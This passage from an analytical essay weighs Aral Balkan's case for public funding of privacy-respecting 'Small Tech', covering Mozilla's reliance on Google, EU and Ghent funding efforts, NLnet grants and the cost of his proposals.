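In another post, Balkan reasons that Google answers to its shareholders, so it must get more than half a billion dollars' worth of value in return. That is probably true, but searches by Firefox users may be worth that much on their own, and Google pays Apple far more for the same default position. Google therefore seems to be paying mainly for traffic rather than respectability.

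Mozilla has been trying to widen its options. In August 2026 Firefox added Startpage, a search engine that promises not to track people, as a built-in choice in five European countries (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). *State of Mozilla 2025* puts the organisation's reserves at about $1.4 billion and says Mozilla will use them to counter the dominance of a few big companies in AI, presumably including Google. Going by Balkan's figure, though, those reserves would replace Google's payments for less than three years.

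### Does it change the law?

This dependence helped Google in an American court case. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He later refused to ban the company's payments for default positions, estimated at more than $26 billion a year, partly because a ban could hurt partners such as Mozilla. In July 2026 the US Justice Department asked an appeals court to overturn that refusal, arguing that restoring competition should take priority over side effects on other markets. Belfiore (2026), in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, reports that Mozilla gets 85% of its American revenue from its deal with Google.

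Mozilla then intervened, warning that without the payments it could have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). An organisation that campaigns against Big Tech is therefore arguing in court that Google should be free to keep paying it, which is a strong example of the problem Balkan sees in taking such money.

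It is a poor example of his fifth premise, however, because what mattered was that Mozilla might not survive without the payments. Mehta had just found that Google broke the law, so he did not mistake it for a good actor, and Mozilla did not need to vouch for Google's character.

Europe's recent record also suggests that regulation doesn't depend much on Big Tech's reputation. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, when Google and Facebook had much better reputations than they do now. After years of scandals, it is negotiating changes that would weaken the law. When France and Germany opposed letting people refuse tracking once for all websites, they warned of harm to European business, a concern that has little to do with Google's reputation. Companies can also lobby officials directly, without a privacy group to vouch for them. Balkan raised corporate lobbying and "institutional corruption" at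 the European Parliament event in 2019, and says that a lobbyist on the panel responded by telling him to use his "inside voice".

Sponsorship probably buys some goodwill, and it may make some recipients more cautious. But politicians can distrust a company and still leave it alone because too many people and businesses rely on it. If that is the main obstacle to regulation, ruining Google's reputation won't be enough. Governments would then have a reason to fund alternatives first, since it is easier to be strict with a company that people can do without.

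## What he wants the EU and other governments to fund

Balkan's case for public funding starts with a complaint about how the EU already spends public money. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that European taxpayers were funding surveillance-based startups. If one succeeds, he argued, a larger American company such as Google or Facebook will probably buy it, and if it fails, taxpayers bear the loss. He concluded that Europe has become Silicon Valley's "unpaid research and development department". His third premise is that venture capital will not fund a replacement for Big Tech because it needs an exit, and this complaint extends that premise to public funds that back the same kind of company. His fourth premise is that money for the replacement must come "from the common purse".

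Part of Balkan's complaint is about who gets the profit, and governments could fix that without doing anything about surveillance. If a public fund bought shares in startups, taxpayers would get some of the price when Google bought one. The rest of his complaint is that the money funds the wrong kind of technology, and owning shares in the startups wouldn't change that.

Balkan says 99.99999% of investment goes to surveillance, but he gives no source. That would leave one euro in ten million for everything else. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open-source work, has a budget of about €15 million a year. Even if that were the only other investment, the total would have to be €150 trillion a year, which is more than the world economy produces.

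The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third, because investors and governments are not the only possible funders. The encrypted messaging app Signal belongs to a non-profit that started with $50 million from Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp. Acton made his fortune when Facebook bought WhatsApp, so the kind of exit that Balkan deplores funded one of the best-known alternatives to Facebook. Still, no government can base a policy on the hope that people who get rich this way will later fund alternatives.

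### The proposals and their cost

At the European Parliament in November 2019, Balkan called for public funding of Small Tech as "the antidote to big tech". He said that reactions ranged from bruised egos to hugs, and that several members had asked to meet him but he had not had time to reply. He has since complained that politicians who say they are glad his foundation exists follow up with an invitation to speak for free.

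In January 2020, Balkan made three proposals to the EU:

- It should stop investing in startups and invest in stayups, which nobody can sell.
- It should create a non-commercial top-level domain (the last part of a web address, like .org), where anyone in the world could register a name for free.
- It should offer every EU citizen a basic virtual private server, which is a small, always-on share of a computer in a data centre.

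In Balkan's proposal, the domain and the server go together. In his example, Jane Smith has her own place at jane.smith.net.eu and Balkan has his at aral.balkan.net.eu. He asks to follow her, she agrees, and they chat privately without a company in between. The domain would be fairly cheap, but the EU could not create a new top-level domain on its own authority and might have to use .eu, as his example does. Somebody would also have to police the domains, because free ones attract spammers and scammers.

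In April 2024, Balkan added a proposal for "the equivalent of VC" for the common good. A funder would pick ten organisations, give them €5 million each, and let them experiment, change direction and cooperate, but not exit. His example of how venture capital works also has ten investments of five million, but a venture capitalist can afford nine failures because the tenth company pays for them. A public fund without exits never gets its money back, so the tools that succeed must be useful enough to justify the whole cost. The failures would at least leave free software for others to reuse.

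The ten organisations would cost €50 million. Balkan doesn't estimate the cost of the servers, but he has suggested a price of €10 a month for hosting one. At that price, hosting would cost €54 billion a year if all of the EU's roughly 450 million people accepted the offer, which is more than a quarter of the EU's annual budget. If one person in a hundred accepted, it would cost €540 million a year.

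These are rough estimates. A government buying in bulk would probably pay less than €10, which is a retail price meant to help support Balkan's foundation. But it would also have to pay for user support and for dealing with abuse. The Small Web's lack of economies of scale, which Balkan likes, would keep costs high too.

A single city would be a more sensible place to start. Ghent, in Belgium, has about 270,000 people, so servers for 1% of them would cost roughly €324,000 a year at Balkan's price. He has already tried something similar there.

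### Ghent, NLnet and the EU's own servers

The work with Ghent began in 2017, according to Small Technology Foundation's *About* page. The foundation's prototype, *Hallo.gent*, gave citizens personal websites at their own domains, with an assistant called Hallobot to guide them through the setup. People could also have used their sites to communicate securely with the city. Balkan says everyone loved the prototype, but the city cancelled the budget when "a conservative local government got elected".

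"Conservative" is an odd description of the government Ghent got after the 2018 elections. The new mayor, Mathias De Clercq, was a liberal, and VRT NWS's *Mathias De Clercq to be Ghent’s new Mayor* lists his nine aldermen as four greens, two socialists, two fellow liberals and a Christian democrat. The Flemish nationalist N-VA, the largest conservative party in Flanders, went into opposition. The previous coalition had also included liberals, alongside socialists and greens, as VRT NWS's *New Ghent coalition unveils its plans* shows. The city government did move a little to the right, since a liberal replaced a socialist as mayor and the Christian democrats won their first cabinet seat in 30 years.

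The new coalition was also still interested in technology. Its policy plan for the City of Ghent, *Beleidsnota Meer dan een slimme stad 2020 2025*, aimed to make the city the technological capital of Europe. None of this explains why the city stopped paying for Balkan's project, and new governments drop their predecessors' projects for many reasons. His conclusion that such work needs funding that can survive an election holds whichever party was responsible.

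The foundation also applied twice to NLnet for money from Next Generation Internet (NGI), an EU funding programme. In 2022 it asked for support for Domain, its hosting system, and NLnet rejected the application after a round of questions. In 2024, someone who had seen that rejection pointed out that NLnet had cited "limited means". Balkan replied that he might keep applying and, if the refusals continued, turn them into "a lovely art piece" for his talks. The foundation applied again that year for money to support his full-time work on the Small Web, and NLnet refused again. In an undated post, Balkan says he has stopped applying because EU money seems to go only to things that already exist, for additions such as new features.

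The EU has had trouble keeping its own alternatives going. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, ran a pilot with one server for Mastodon and one for the video platform PeerTube. Forty institutions opened Mastodon accounts and six used PeerTube. The supervisor called the pilot a great success, but after two years no institution would take over the servers, and they closed in May 2024.

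Balkan said this was "par for the course", and it does support his complaint that public bodies pay for trials and not for upkeep. It also casts doubt on his plan for citizens' servers. If none of forty institutions would look after two servers, it is hard to see which of them would look after several million. (The European Commission now has a Mastodon server of its own.)

### Small grants or large ones

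NLnet's approach is almost the opposite of the one Balkan proposed in 2024. Ströbele Romero interviewed Michiel Leenaars, the foundation's director of strategy, in *Any dependency is a bad thing* (2026). NLnet has funded more than 1,450 projects in about 80 countries, with grants of €5,000 to €50,000, and also helps with things like security audits and legal questions. Leenaars thinks most problems need individual experts to solve them and components that fit together, rather than a billion-dollar project.

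Balkan calls the EU's approach "piecemeal funding for features" and applying for the money "begging for scraps". He proposes ten grants, each worth a hundred times as much as NLnet's largest.

Small grants work well for repairs and components. A developer might fix a flaw in an encryption library for €30,000, and the library's existing maintainers would maintain it afterwards. The Small Web is usable by people without technical knowledge only if the server, the domain registration and the social application all work together, and somebody has to keep them working for years. A €50,000 grant won't pay for that. But the public loses very little when a small grant fails, whereas funders need a lot of confidence in an organisation to give it €5 million before anyone knows whether its idea works.

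A funder could use small grants to find promising projects, then give a few of them steady funding for five or ten years. NLnet's 1,450 projects, which don't include Balkan's, would be good candidates.

Germany has gone some way in this direction. In April 2026, Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* announced a €614,000 agreement with the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency. That is more than twelve times NLnet's maximum grant and about an eighth of what Balkan wants for each organisation. Mastodon is hiring two developers for the work, which will take about two years. They will make it easier for servers to share blocklists and media storage, and later add end-to-end encryption for private messages. Mastodon will share €90,000 of the money with other projects that adopt two of its new protocols.

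Balkan named Mastodon in 2018 as one of the alternatives that had little or no funding, so the agreement is progress by his standard. It also fits his complaint, because it pays for features in existing software.

### Dependence, choice and demand

When Balkan proposed the ten grants on Mastodon, one reader replied that he had described a government subsidy, and that subsidies produce companies "tethered to the state". The reader asked for a list of state-founded companies that could survive on their own revenue. Balkan said he would discuss that once militaries had to survive on theirs. He saw nothing wrong with using taxes to pay for technology for the common good.

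This is a fair answer to the demand for profit, since nobody expects a public library to make one. But it does not address the danger of depending on a single funder, who can stop paying, as Ghent did, or attach conditions. The danger is greater for private messaging than for most public services, because governments sometimes want to read the messages. Since 2022, EU lawmakers have argued over a proposal that could require messaging services to scan for child abuse material. An organisation that got most of its income from Brussels might hesitate to campaign against such a law.

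Balkan's technical design helps here, because a government that pays for an encrypted server still can't read its contents, and people can move free software to another host. Another reader suggested giving the fund enough money at the start to last about five years, so it could look for other sources if a government pulled out. That would have protected the Ghent project better than anything Balkan suggested in reply.

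He also admitted that he was designing the Small Web to pay for itself because he doesn't trust public funding. In a separate thread, he said he would "much rather" be sustainable and independent than rely on money that "shifts with the political winds". This is in tension with the fourth premise, because if hosting fees can sustain the Small Web, public money might make it grow faster but isn't the only way to build it.

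Any fund that backs ten organisations has to choose them. Officials who choose badly lose taxpayers' money and usually keep their jobs, whereas investors lose their own money or at least their clients. In *#280 Aral Balkan tackling the big world with the Small Web*, a podcast interview with Timothée Bourguignon, Balkan recalled telling the European Parliament that the fund should not be under government control. He wanted independent organisations to do the work, under rules that stopped them from selling out to Facebook or Google. But he did not explain who would choose them or how to measure success. His own foundation would be an obvious applicant, and the one public funder he has described applying to has turned it down twice.

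He mentions a better idea in passing elsewhere in the interview. A city could post codes to its citizens, who would use them instead of paying €10 a month for a place on the Small Web. If the codes worked with any host that met the rules, citizens would choose which hosts received the money, and officials would only have to set the rules. The city would also pay only for the servers that people wanted.

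A reader told Balkan that hardly anyone would pay for a place on the Small Web, since almost nobody pays for Facebook, Gmail or WhatsApp. Balkan answered that his foundation would be fine with 5,000 paid domains. At €10 a month each, they would bring in €600,000 a year before costs. In the same thread, he said the foundation received €457 a month from patrons, and contrasted this with the $2.6 million a startup had raised for a social network where people could only say "Yo!".

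Five thousand customers would support a two-person foundation, but they would not replace Facebook, which is the goal of "regulate and replace". Public funding could make servers free for users, but Facebook is already free, and people use it mainly because their friends do. A free server would not change that. A city is a good place to try an alternative, because neighbours and parents at the same school could join together. The Ghent project ended before anyone could find out whether they would.

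### European champions

In 2025, Balkan attacked the European Commission's startup policy in a sarcastic post, asking who was going to be "the European Elon Musk". He accused the EU of trying to recreate Silicon Valley while claiming to have no money for small, decentralised technology. He added that his own foundation had received no EU money in ten years.

The EU has since put much more money into the policy he was attacking. On 4 August 2026 the Commission completed the legal steps for the Scaleup Europe Fund, which aims to raise €5 billion to stop growing companies from leaving Europe for lack of finance (ABC Color, *Bruselas culmina los trámites de su fondo de 5.000 millones*, 2026). The Swedish investment firm EQT manages the fund, which will invest between €30 million and €300 million in each company (Zamfir, *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*,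 2026). A medium-sized investment could therefore pay for all ten of Balkan's organisations.

Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Europe's $6B Tech Fund Just Made Its First Big Investment* that the fund's first investment went to ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites. Observing the ground from space is a kind of surveillance, but ICEYE does not make its money from profiles of web users, so Balkan's description of EU-backed startups as "surveillance-based" is too broad.

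In November 2026, seven EU countries committed about €2 billion to a separate programme for fast-growing companies, and banks, pension funds and other institutions said they intended to invest more than €8 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). Kitson's *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (2026) describes a proposal from later that month for a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. The fund would have €50 billion, a thousand times what Balkan's ten organisations would cost, to buy large stakes in technology companies so that they stay in Europe.

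Supporters of this policy agree with Balkan that Europe loses its successful companies to American money and that governments should pay to prevent it, but they differ from him on what to do with the companies that stay. EuroStack, a campaign for home-grown European technology from chips to software, wants governments to favour European suppliers to help them grow. Balkan would ask what those suppliers do with people's data. A public stake might stop Google from buying a company, but it would not stop the company from profiling people, and the state would share the profits if the company did so. He rejected Mazzucato's data repository for much the same reason.

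Leenaars is closer to Balkan here. He sees some benefit in hosting services in Europe, but says a European address "doesn't make it honest". He thinks companies stay honest when their customers can leave, and he wants essential software to be a public good that everyone helps to fund.

The EU has taken up some of this. In *The EU Open Source Strategy*, from June 2026, the European Commission lists limited long-term funding among the problems of open source and promises an instrument to pay for maintenance. It also complains that companies outside Europe often capture the economic value of open-source projects, and calls for "viable open source business models". Balkan can welcome the maintenance money, but he would not count a profitable European software company as a success in itself.

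A pilot for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund, separate from the similarly named €50 billion equity fund, supports open-source software that other software depends on. The EU and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency are jointly funding it. Until 30 November 2026, the agency was asking developers what the fund should cover. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* includes shared protocols and tools but excludes products that only one vendor's customers use. Kitten, Balkan's development kit, might qualify if other people built on it, but a finished social application for the public would be less likely to.

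The EU has discontinued NGI, the programme that twice turned Balkan down. Leenaars says that its successor, the Open Internet Stack, has a smaller budget and more constraints. Far more organisations have applied than it can fund, and NLnet did not know whether it would get any of the 2026 money. There is no new budget for 2027, so unless the Commission steps in, the next chance for funding will come with the EU's long-term budget in 2028.
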